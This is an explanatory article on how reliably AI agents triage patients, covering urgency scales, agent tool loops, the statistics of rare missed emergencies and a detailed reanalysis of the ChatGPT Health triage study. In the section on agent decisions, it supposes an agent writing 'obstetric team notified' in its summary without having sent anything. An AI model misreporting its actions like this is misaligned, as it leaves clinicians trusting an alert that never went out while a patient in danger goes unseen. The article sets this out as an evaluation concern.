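# How reliable AI agents are at clinical triage, and how often they miss rare dangerous cases

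## What triage is, and how an agent differs from a chatbot

Triage is deciding how urgently a patient needs care and where to send them. Nurses do it at the front desk of an emergency department, on telephone advice lines, and in clinics when they go through the morning's messages. Armies have always sorted their wounded (Basu, 2026, *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*), but the modern rule of treating the most dangerously wounded first, regardless of rank, comes from the French army surgeon Dominique-Jean Larrey. Any service with more patients than staff has to choose whom to see first, even if it only goes by who arrived first or complained most.

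Software now does part of this sorting in emergency departments, on nurse lines, in patient portals (the websites and apps through which patients write to their clinic) and in consumer chatbots. The newest software runs on large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained on text to read and write language. Some of these systems are chatbots, which only answer messages. Others are agents, which take several steps, choose which data to fetch, assign an urgency and pass the case on. An agent can catch emergencies that a chatbot cannot detect by finding facts the patient left out, but it may also fail to look for those facts.

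### Urgency scales

Triage scales for patients tend to be short. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), researchers had OpenAI's consumer health chatbot choose one of four levels. A meant that the patient could stay at home and monitor their symptoms, B that they should see a doctor in the next few weeks, C that they should do so within 24 to 48 hours, and D that they should go to the emergency department now. Each level specifies an action and a time, which makes answers fairly easy to mark, although the researchers accepted either of two neighboring levels for many of the test cases.

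American emergency departments mostly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels, with 1 the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) has the nurse work through four questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the patient need an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing? If so, level 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, level 2.
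3. How many kinds of resources (lab tests, imaging, intravenous fluids and so on) will the patient probably use? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, none means level 5.
4. Are the vital signs worrying? An adult with a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or blood oxygen below 92% gets a second look and perhaps a higher level.

Levels 3 to 5 therefore measure expected workload more than danger, so nurses rely mainly on the second question to catch dangerous cases (patients whose condition could kill or cause lasting harm if care comes late). Nurses find that question hard. The handbook cites research that found they were about 43% accurate on it and 59% accurate at assigning ESI levels overall, which makes their decisions an unreliable standard for judging triage software.

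The scales also don't convert neatly into one another. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales tie each level to a maximum wait, but the ESI sets no waiting times, so "level 2" and "within 24 hours" measure somewhat different things.

### The two errors

Under-triage means giving a case a lower urgency than it needs, and over-triage means giving it a higher one. Under-triage harms the patient, whose condition gets worse while they wait. Over-triage mostly harms other people, who wait longer because the department fills up. It also leads to one unnecessary test after another, and the over-triaged patient is billed for them.

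Basu cites a 2023 audit by Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, which compared the ESI level staff assigned at 5,315,176 adult emergency visits with what each visit turned out to require. Staff over-triaged 28.9% of visits and under-triaged 3.3% (176,131 visits). Most errors were on the cautious side, but the under-triage rate is a share of all visits, including those for minor problems such as sprained ankles. Among patients who went on to need a lifesaving intervention, staff had placed only about two-thirds in the most urgent group on arrival.

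*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026), a perspective article on triage without clinicians, argues that it is worth accepting quite a lot of over-triage to avoid one miss. It puts the harm of missing a bleed around the brain orders of magnitude above the harm of an unneeded scan. But it doesn't recommend referring everyone. Staff who get too many false alarms stop responding to alarms, and a real emergency in a queue of fifty "urgent" cases waits almost as long as one that nobody flagged.

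### What a chatbot does with a headache

In an invented example, a woman writes to her clinic that she has had a bad headache since last night. She doesn't mention that she gave birth six days ago, or that her home cuff showed a blood pressure of 162/104 yesterday evening, but both facts are in her record.

Together they make this an emergency, because high blood pressure with a headache soon after birth can be a sign of pre-eclampsia, which can lead to seizures or a stroke. The ESI handbook assigns level 2 to any pregnant or postpartum patient whose systolic pressure (the upper number) is above 150, even with no other symptoms. On the four-letter scale she is a D. The vital-sign cutoffs in the fourth ESI question don't include blood pressure, so 162 is an automatic level 2 only because she recently gave birth, and a triage system needs to know both facts.

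A chatbot works in one pass. The LLM receives the developer's standing instructions and the patient's message, then generates a reply from that text and its training. The training very likely covered the danger of headaches after birth, but nothing in the message connects that knowledge to this woman. Because most headaches are not dangerous, a B with advice about fluids and painkillers would be a sensible response to her message, even though it could kill her.

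The ChatGPT Health researchers tested this situation by instructing the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even when it would normally have asked a question first.

Outside such a test, a chatbot can ask questions, and one good question ("Are you pregnant, or have you given birth recently?") would supply most of the missing information here. But the model has to ask it and the patient has to answer, and the Emergency Nurses Association warns that patients may not disclose a pregnancy or a recent birth. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a similar failure in a constructed case. A 41-year-old woman reports a headache to a triage tool but doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. The tool never asks how the headache started and sends her to routine follow-up.

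### What an agent does with the same headache

People argued for years over what "agent" means. The software developer Simon Willison now settles for a short definition: an LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. A tool here is any outside software that the model can send requests to, and each request is a tool call. For the headache, a run that goes well looks like this:

1. The agent receives the message, a description of its job, and a list of tools. Some tools read the record (diagnoses, visits, medications, home readings) and some act on the world (page a clinician, message the patient).
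2. The LLM writes a tool call, say for recent hospital visits.
3. The record system returns the result, a delivery six days ago, and the surrounding program adds it to the text that the LLM works from.
4. The LLM runs again on the longer text. A headache this soon after birth makes blood pressure the obvious thing to check, so the next call requests home readings for the past week. Back comes 162/104.
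5. The LLM can now fetch more, such as her medications, or stop. It stops.
6. It assigns a D.
7. It pages the on-call obstetric clinician and sends the patient a message to go in now.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026), a set of 100 tasks that Stanford researchers built on real patient records, defines the loop formally. At turn *t*, the LLM chooses a tool call *a*<sub>t</sub> based on its instruction *I* and the results so far, *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>t−1</sub>. The record system returns a new result *o*<sub>t</sub>, and the loop repeats until the agent gives a final response or reaches a step limit. The agent sees only the parts of the record it has requested, so a blood pressure reading it never fetches can't inform its answer, even if the reading is in the record.

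This system is an agent because it chooses what to do next. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide first published in December 2024, distinguishes agents, in which the LLM directs its own steps, from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance. The setup in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) is closer to a workflow. Models compared patient portal messages by urgency, and researchers included record data with the messages when it was available. The researchers told the models that two patients with the same symptoms can have different needs because of an earlier diagnosis.

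A clinic could likewise attach the delivery date and the week's blood pressure readings to every message from a woman who has recently given birth. For this patient, that would probably be safer than an agent, which might not look them up. But it wouldn't help a patient whose decisive fact the programmers hadn't thought to include, and that is the main argument for agents in triage. The same LLM can be used in a chatbot, a workflow or an agent, so testing it in one doesn't establish how well it will do in another.

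### Four decisions, and four new ways to miss

The good run above contained four decisions that a chatbot working from the message alone never makes.

The agent had to decide what to look up. If it had opened only the medication and allergy lists, it would have given the same answer as the chatbot. An agent can also look in the right place and retrieve the wrong value. *ART* (2026) traced the failures of agents on an existing set of record-search tasks and found that they frequently missed laboratory values that were in the record. In other cases they returned an older value as the latest one, apparently because their query didn't sort results by date. For the woman with the headache, an agent making this mistake could report a normal blood pressure from mid-pregnancy instead of last night's reading.

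The agent also has to choose how far back to search. A search of the past 24 hours finds the blood pressure but misses the birth. A search of the past year finds both, but if the tool returns an average, twelve readings of 120 and one of 162 become a harmless-looking 123. Agents do get time windows wrong. *ESL-Bench* (2026), a test on synthetic health records, included a question about the average resting heart rate in the 14 days before a certain event. GPT-5.2, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, counted back from the day the event ended instead of the day it began, so the window included part of the event and the average was too high. The other LLMs tested with tools systematically made the same kind of mistake.

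Knowing when to stop may be harder than either. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) lets a model respond to an incomplete case by deciding on the evidence so far, asking for more, or handing the case to a clinician. Some developers also set a hard limit. Sentinel, which *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested at the company that built it, is allowed 15 reasoning turns per case. Within such a limit, the model still has to judge whether it has enough information.

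Feng, Lu and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, measured that judgment directly in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026). They turned 1,050 published case reports into sequences of single observations. After each observation, a model could wait or commit to one of ten diagnoses. Three other LLMs had marked the point where the evidence first became sufficient, and the team kept only cases where all three agreed. The smallest of the nine models, Qwen3-8B, committed too early in 99.1% of cases. Larger and newer models did so less, but they often kept waiting after they had enough evidence, or never answered. Switching on extended reasoning raised the rate of early answers to between 94.1% and 99.7% in the seven models tested that way.

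These models were naming diagnoses, but triage requires less. An agent that knows the delivery date and the blood pressure of 162/104 can raise the alarm without knowing the cause. The dangerous error is to stop gathering information before it has both. Stopping late does less harm per case, though delay is risky with a headache like this one.

Last, the agent had to decide whom to alert. It could assign a D but send it to an inbox that nobody opens until Monday, or page the clinic where she was a patient before the pregnancy. It could also write "obstetric team notified" in its summary without having sent anything, so Liu and colleagues check orders and referrals against the record system itself rather than relying on the agent's account. Across the 12 LLMs they tested, failures were spread over finding data, reasoning about them and carrying out the action.

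Errors in a sequence add up, as Anthropic's guide also warns, so an agent that is good at every step can be noticeably worse at the whole job. If each of the four decisions were right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would be right only about 81% of the time. Real agents don't follow this arithmetic exactly, because a later step can correct an earlier one, as when a blood pressure of 162 prompts a search for the reason.

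### Who could catch a miss

The consequences of a wrong answer depend on how much the system may do alone. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) sorts medical LLMs into four levels: giving general information, organizing data, making recommendations about a particular patient, and acting under human supervision, such as by drafting an order and queuing it for sign-off. Each level also has the unsolved problems of the levels below it. For triage, a division into three arrangements is more useful, the last of which allows more autonomy than the paper's fourth level.

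The system may advise only the patient. If it tells the woman with the headache to rest and see a doctor next week, no other part of the service will catch the mistake. A partner or a midwife on a home visit might, but otherwise she has to catch it herself. She knows both missing facts, that she has given birth and what her blood pressure cuff read, but she may not know that they matter, and a calm, well-written answer gives her a reason to stop worrying.

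Or the system may sort a queue that a nurse reviews. People usually mean this arrangement when they say that a human is in the loop. How much it protects the patient depends on when the nurse reaches her message and what the nurse sees then. If the agent places the message 40th of 60 and the nurse reviews ten an hour, the nurse will reach it in about four hours, if the shift lasts that long. The nurse has a good chance of catching a dangerous case if the screen shows the home readings next to the message, but with only the message and the agent's summary, the nurse has roughly the same information as the chatbot did.

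Reviewers also tend to accept what they are shown. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study of an LLM advice tool in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics, where harmful recommendations appeared in 7.8% of encounters and clinicians fully or partly adopted them in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found that no patient was harmed as a result. Unlike a nurse working through a message queue, those clinicians were seeing the patients themselves.

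Finally, the system may close the message and book the routine appointment without any review. A miss is then discovered only if the patient writes again, calls an ambulance or arrives at a hospital. An audit comparing closed cases with patients' later outcomes would come too late to help her, but it could find a pattern of misses and might prevent the next one.

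## The statistics of rare misses

An error rate is a fraction, and when emergencies are rare, most of the difficulty comes from the denominator. Suppose a clinic receives 100,000 messages, 100 of them from patients in danger. This is a hypothetical base rate of 1 in 1,000, and real rates vary between services. System A flags none of the messages, while System B flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 5,000 harmless ones.

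| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous messages flagged | 0 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Other messages flagged | 0 of 99,900 | 5,000 of 99,900 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| Miss rate | 100% | 10% |
| Specificity | 100% | 95.0% |
| Precision | none (no flags) | 1.8% |

System A is 99.9% accurate even though it misses every emergency, because only one in a thousand messages is dangerous. System B is far safer, although it makes about fifty times as many mistakes.

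Agents make this more confusing because they add denominators. If System A makes ten tool calls per message, about what Sentinel averaged in the test by Kim and colleagues, and the messages come from 40,000 patients, its 100 misses amount to 0.01% of tool calls, 0.1% of messages, 0.25% of patients and 100% of dangerous cases. All four figures are correct, and a developer could advertise any of them, but only the last is a miss rate, which is the share of dangerous cases the system misses. Errors per tool call help engineers debug the agent, but nobody can convert them into a miss rate without knowing which bad calls lead to the wrong urgency level.

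### When a test finds no misses

Suppose an agent handles *n* dangerous cases and misses none. Its true miss rate *p* could still be above zero, since the agent may just have been lucky. If the cases are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual convention is to look for the miss rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

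*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. Drug safety researchers use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarize such trials, warns that zero events don't show that a drug is harmless.

With 24 dangerous cases and no misses, the miss rate could still be as high as about 12%. Getting that upper limit below 1% takes 299 dangerous cases without a miss, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995, as Kaur (2026) also calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a clinic would need about 299,000 unselected messages on average to collect 299 dangerous ones, and nearly 330,000 to be 95% sure of getting that many. Clinicians would have to check every message to find out which ones were dangerous.

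Good systems will also often fail this test. An agent with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would miss at least one of the 299 cases about 78% of the time. A test that allows one miss needs 473 cases to support the same claim. Testers have to choose between these plans in advance, because adding cases after a miss until the numbers look acceptable would invalidate the result.

The rule applies separately to each group of patients a claim covers. If only ten of the 299 cases involve women who have recently given birth, finding no misses in those ten is compatible with a miss rate of up to 26% in that group. (The 26% comes from the exact formula. The 3/*n* shortcut, which is less accurate when *n* is small, gives 30%.) So an agent could pass the overall test even if the test provided little evidence about how it handles the headache after birth.

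### One miss in 24

Sentinel missed one of 24 emergencies, a miss rate of 4.2%. The standard exact method, Clopper-Pearson, gives a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 21% for the true miss rates compatible with that result. A test on 24 emergencies would produce one or more misses only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 0.1%, and one or none only 2.5% of the time if it were 21%.

A common shortcut is to assume that the observed rate follows a bell curve, then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. Here that gives a range of −4% to 12%, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out much of the higher range that should worry a clinic. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the bell curve for AI tests with many questions, but *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. Most tests include fewer dangerous cases than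 that, even when they have thousands of items in total.

Even the exact interval accounts only for chance in which cases ended up in the test. It assumes that the reference standard is correct, but Sentinel's standard was a majority vote of clinicians who often disagreed with one another.

### Running the same case again

An LLM can give different answers to the same case, so researchers often run each case several times. Ten runs of 30 emergencies produce 300 answers, but these are not enough to support a claim of a miss rate under 1%, because answers to the same case are not independent. An agent that tends to overlook recent births, for example, will probably miss the same woman's emergency repeatedly.

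A formula from survey statistics puts a number on this. Let *m* be the number of runs per case and *r* the correlation between two runs of the same case. If *r* is 0, two runs of one patient are no more alike than runs of two different patients, and if *r* is 1, repeating a run adds nothing. When each answer has variance σ², the sum of *m* answers has variance *m*σ² from the answers themselves plus *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² from the pairs. The total is *m*σ² multiplied by

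1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

This factor is called the design effect, and dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size. For 30 emergencies run ten times each with *r* = 0.8, the design effect is 8.2, so the 300 answers are equivalent to about 37 independent ones. Running each case a million times would add less than one to the effective sample size, which can't rise above 30/0.8 = 37.5. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in LLMs, uses the same formula and calls pooling repeated answers a form of pseudoreplication, which means counting one thing several times.

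Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel five times on each of 100 readings and measured an agreement between runs of 0.85 (Fleiss' kappa, which works roughly like *r* here). The 500 runs therefore give about as much information as 114 independent ones. The evidence on emergencies is weaker still, because Sentinel answered "emergency" in 18 runs, which could have come from as few as four readings. Kim and colleagues also reported that Sentinel caught 39 of 40 emergencies when they compared it with individual clinicians, but that count includes the same reading up to three times, once for each clinician who reviewed it.

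Different versions of one vignette raise the same problem. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, reanalyzed 576 cases from the ChatGPT Health test, 64 of them emergencies. The original researchers had written each vignette in 16 versions, changing details such as the patient's race and sex, so the 64 emergencies are based on four underlying patients. If *r* between versions were 0.5, the 64 would provide as much information as seven or eight independent cases. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one popular reading test, which is equivalent to having about one-ninth as many independent questions.

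Kaur also warns against reporting only the number of harmful prompts when each prompt has several responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an LLM from 2023, reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses per prompt. Readers can't work out from this how often a single response was harmful, though a user gets only one. Kaur also advises against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for confidence intervals, which needs a whole number of independent cases. A statistical model that includes the correlation between cases is better.

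Repeated runs do show whether a patient would get the same answer twice. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 LLMs on office-style software jobs for Postman, a company that makes tools for such work. Given five attempts, every model solved between 85% and 92% of the jobs at least once, but the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%. A patient with a headache gets one run, so a system that is right about her case in four runs out of five has a one-in-five chance of missing it.

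### Tests with extra emergencies

Unselected messages contain so few emergencies that researchers usually build tests with a much higher share of them. This doesn't distort sensitivity or specificity, because each is calculated within a single group, either emergencies or non-emergencies. But it badly distorts precision and accuracy, which depend on the proportion of emergencies in the test.

In the 576 cases that Yamin and colleagues analyzed, 11% were emergencies. ChatGPT Health, in an early-2026 version that is no longer available, caught about 48% of them and sent about 10% of the other cases to the emergency department. It therefore made about 31 correct referrals and 51 false alarms, a precision of 38%. Weighting each kind of case by its real share divided by its share in the test estimates the results at another base rate. If 1 in 1,000 messages were an emergency, each emergency would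 get a weight of 0.001/0.111, or 0.009, and each other case a weight of 0.999/0.889, or 1.12. With the same two rates, 100,000 messages would produce 48 correct referrals and 9,990 false alarms. Precision would fall from 38% to 0.5%, while accuracy would rise from 85% to 90%.

In general, with sensitivity *Se*, specificity *Sp* and base rate *b*:

precision = *Se* × *b* / [*Se* × *b* + (1 − *Sp*)(1 − *b*)]

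Reweighting can correct for the share of dangerous cases in a test, but not for how those cases differ from real ones. If the emergencies in a test are mostly textbook heart attacks and the ones in the clinic's inbox are mostly vague messages from people who leave out the important fact, the sensitivity measured on the test won't carry over to the clinic. Kaur makes the more general point that without an assumption linking test cases to real use, a perfect test score places no limit on the failure rate in practice. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of cases that are missing from the test. The analysis of 576 cases left out 384 in which physicians thought the patient needed urgent attention but weren't sure about the emergency department, and a real inbox contains such patients.

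Researchers can also add more of the cases they expect the system to get wrong to a test. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) takes this approach with three small LLMs on school mathematics problems. The models' failures clustered in certain kinds of problem, so sampling those more heavily reduced the number of tests needed to estimate a very low failure rate. A triage team could similarly oversample messages from women who have recently given birth, provided it recorded how much more often it picked them and reweighted the results. The method depends on a good guess about where the failures are, and it helps little with kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

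### Ten steps at 99%

An agent that takes ten steps, each with a 99% chance of being right, gets all ten right with probability 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%. At 69 steps, the probability drops below half. This calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the agent never corrects one, but neither assumption holds for real agents.

Take independence first. If each of ten steps is right 99% of the time on average, the chance that all ten are right can't be lower than 90.0%, because ten 1% chances of an error add up to 10% at most. It can be as high as 99%, if the errors all fall in the same few runs. So dependence can lower the ten-step result by less than half a point, but it can raise it by almost nine. (Over 100 steps there is room in both directions, since independence predicts 37% and the possible range runs from 0% to 99%.)

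Wan and colleagues found a large effect of this kind. On chains of 20 dependent jobs, the 19 models they tested passed 74.4% of the time, while multiplying the pass rates for the single jobs predicted 41.4%. Part of the gap arises because the grader didn't check every intermediate result. The rest probably arises because errors cluster, since a model that gets the early jobs in a chain right tends to get the later ones right too.

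When failures cluster, the average improves, but particular patients may be worse off. If an agent always fails in the same 1% of runs, those where an important fact is somewhere unusual in the record, the overall figure looks better than it would if failures were independent, but one group of patients bears nearly all the errors.

The calculation goes wrong in the other direction when a developer measures the 99% on single steps and accuracy then falls over a long run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated this effect with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge, in which LLMs looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. The team then rewrote the record of each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. By the hundredth turn, accuracy was lower than at the start even with a perfect record, and it was lower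 still when the record contained more errors. Earlier mistakes did not affect the "thinking" models they tested, which reason at length before answering. Developers have since replaced most of the models in the study, so the size of the effect may well have changed.

Researchers disagree about whether the risk per step is constant. Toby Ord argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that a constant risk for each minute of human working time fitted the available data well. In 2026 he concluded instead that the risk falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the risk within each task never changed, because the agents still going late in a task are mostly the ones with easy tasks. So in triage, a single curve fitted to many kinds of patient can't show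 whether the tenth step is riskier than the first for any one of them.

Repairing errors raises the success rate. If the agent noticed and fixed 60% of its errors, each step would in effect be right 99.6% of the time instead of 99%, and ten steps would succeed 96% of the time instead of 90%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, illustrate this for longer runs with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. With no repair, about 10% of runs get through 100 steps without failing. With a 25% chance of repair at each contaminated step, about 60% do.

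An agent can only repair an error that it notices. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) inserted faults into the tools used by six LLMs, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. When a tool returned an explicit error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of trials. When it returned a wrong but plausible value, they did so in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no inserted fault. An old blood pressure reading returned as the latest one is a fault of the harder kind to notice, because a value like 118/76 looks normal.

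Wang and colleagues also used an LLM to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record had contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) concludes from tests in three other fields that catching the first error matters more than making errors rarer. That seems right for triage too, although a short triage run has few steps in which to catch an error. The 90% is best treated as a rough starting point, and a clinic should measure how often complete runs end with the right urgency.

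### The misses nobody checks

All of these calculations assume that somebody knows which cases were dangerous. In a working clinic, staff usually look closely at the patients the system flagged and don't examine the others. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages are dangerous. An agent flags 1,000 messages, and clinicians confirm that 60 of those are dangerous. The other 40 dangerous messages are among the 99,000 that nobody checked, so the clinic would calculate a sensitivity of 100% from its records when the true figure is 60%.

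This is verification bias, an old problem in medical testing. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals that found it in 54% of them. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which doctors also check some unflagged patients. A scan flags 100 of 500 people. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 and find disease in 50. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find disease in 5. Among people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%.

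We can correct this by scaling the results for each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 flagged patients had the disease, about 67 of all 100 flagged patients did, and if 5 of 40 unflagged patients had it, about 50 of all 400 unflagged patients did. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cases, or 57%. This reweighting works only if the checked patients resemble the unchecked ones in the same group. The estimate also depends heavily on a few biopsy results. If the doctors had found two diseased patients among the 40 instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one it would have been 87%.

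Rare emergencies make that fragility much worse. If the clinic audits a random 1,000 of its 99,000 unflagged messages, it should expect to find 0.4 of the 40 missed emergencies, and it has about a two in three chance of finding none. By the rule of three, finding no misses in 1,000 messages is consistent with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or nearly 300 missed emergencies among the 99,000. An audit that found no misses would therefore place the agent's sensitivity only between about 17% and 100%.

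A better audit would oversample the unflagged patients most likely to be in danger, or follow up all patients by tracking hospital admissions and deaths. Follow-up is biased when flagged and unflagged patients get different checks. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes how using a better check for positive results than for negative ones makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. For example, if flagged patients see a doctor, but the clinic assumes that unflagged patients were fine unless its own hospital admits them, it will count the decision not to flag a woman as correct even if she has a stroke in another city.

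### How likely is likely enough

Even with perfectly measured error rates, somebody has to decide how much suspicion justifies a referral. Let *p* now be the probability that a patient is in danger, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Referring the patient goes wrong only if there is no danger, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Not referring goes wrong only if there is danger, at an expected cost of *pM*. Referral is the cheaper choice when

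*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

which rearranges to

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for referral is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If it is ten times as bad, the ratio Yamin and colleagues use as their example, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A clinic that chooses the 1% threshold accepts that 99 of every 100 patients who just meet it won't have needed the referral.

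At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a message with no useful information leaves the probability of danger at 0.1%, well below the 1% threshold for referral. The clinic would refer a patient only if the evidence raised the odds of danger about tenfold. Referring every patient who writes in would make sense only if a miss were more than 999 times as bad as a false alarm.

The formula also shows when a flag is worth acting on. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, precision must be above 1%. The system with 48% sensitivity and a 10% false alarm rate had a precision of 0.5% at this base rate, so the clinic would do better to ignore its flags. They become worth following up only when a miss is more than about 208 times as bad as a false alarm. System B's precision of 1.8% is well above the 1% threshold.

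*F*, and therefore the threshold, depends on how the clinic responds to a flag. A five-minute call from a nurse is much cheaper than a night in the emergency department, so a clinic can reasonably call patients at a far lower probability than it would require before sending them to hospital. *F* also rises as false alarms accumulate and the queue grows.

The formula also needs calibrated probabilities, meaning ones that match how often patients are in fact emergencies. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the LLMs they tested ranked patients well by risk but were poorly calibrated, so an LLM's "1%" may correspond to a real risk of 5%. A clinic can instead choose the cutoff using cases that its own clinicians have reviewed, or it can tell the LLM how much worse a miss is, which moved capable models' referrals in the intended direction. If the clinic does neither, the LLM's referrals will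 still imply a ratio of *M* to *F* that the clinic didn't choose.

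## Written test cases: how often emergencies are missed

A vignette is a short written description of a patient, used as a test case. Researchers can write as many emergencies as they like, but their choice of which ones to write can largely determine the miss rate they measure. The best-known result of this kind, that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies, comes from two invented patients.

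### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on January 7, 2026. Two days later, a team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai began testing it through the ordinary web interface. They logged the underlying model as GPT-5 mini in its thinking mode. *Nature Medicine* published the results in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*.

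The team wrote 30 scenarios, from a sore throat to a diabetic emergency, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added vital signs, examination findings and lab results. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants by switching four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. This produced 960 responses, each in a new conversation.

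Three physicians on the team set the correct answers, using published guidelines, and agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). Half of the vignettes had a single correct level. The other half, where either of two neighboring levels counted, can't reveal much about missed emergencies. When both "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now" counted as correct, ChatGPT Health chose one of the two 99.5% of the time. The headline results come from the vignettes with a single correct level:

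| Correct level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor in the next few weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The system triaged 35% of non-urgent cases and 48% of emergencies correctly, so its error rates were 65% and 52%. The study's abstract gives the 35% and 48% figures after mentioning failures at the "clinical extremes", but doesn't say what they measure. epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), a news summary for clinicians, mistakenly presents them as error rates.

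The 64 emergency responses concern two patients. One is a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. In the version with test results, blood oxygen is 93–94% and blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast and clear carbon dioxide quickly, so a raised level suggests the patient is tiring. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this patient in 28 of 32 responses. Its explanations typically included the fact that the patient could still speak in full sentences.

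The other patient is a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged this case in 5 of 32 responses. All five errors occurred when it was given lab results, and it sometimes described the normal potassium and kidney values as reassuring. When given only the symptoms, it chose the emergency department all 16 times.

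During peer review, the team added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Across all six emergencies, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%. However, the team ran the added cases on January 27, and OpenAI may have changed the system by then. One reviewer, in the published *Peer Review File*, concluded that the system handled emergencies better than the paper had first suggested. The reviewer also objected that 960 responses weren't 960 separate tests if the variants hardly changed the answers.

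The team acknowledged that the emergency sample was small but argued that 52% was probably a lower bound, because real patients write less clearly than vignette writers. Their own data don't support that very well, since ChatGPT Health missed the two original emergencies less often when it had only symptoms and history (15 of 32) than when it also had test results (18 of 32). The team also hadn't tried other wordings of the prompt, so they couldn't say whether a more natural message would raise or lower the miss rate.

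They also checked a banner that is supposed to direct people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line, and found it in 41 of 224 responses to seven scenarios. Senior author Girish Nadkarni called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in Mount Sinai's press release, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), but the counts look more erratic than inverted. For one patient who had identified a method, the banner appeared in all 16 responses to the version without lab results and in none of the 16 to the version with them. It never appeared for two other patients who had identified a method, one of them a sleep-deprived new parent.

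### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, asked how much of the 52% came from the exam-style prompt, which required a letter as the answer and didn't let the model ask questions. The team, mostly at Macquarie University in Sydney, reported no outside funding or competing interests. They couldn't get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

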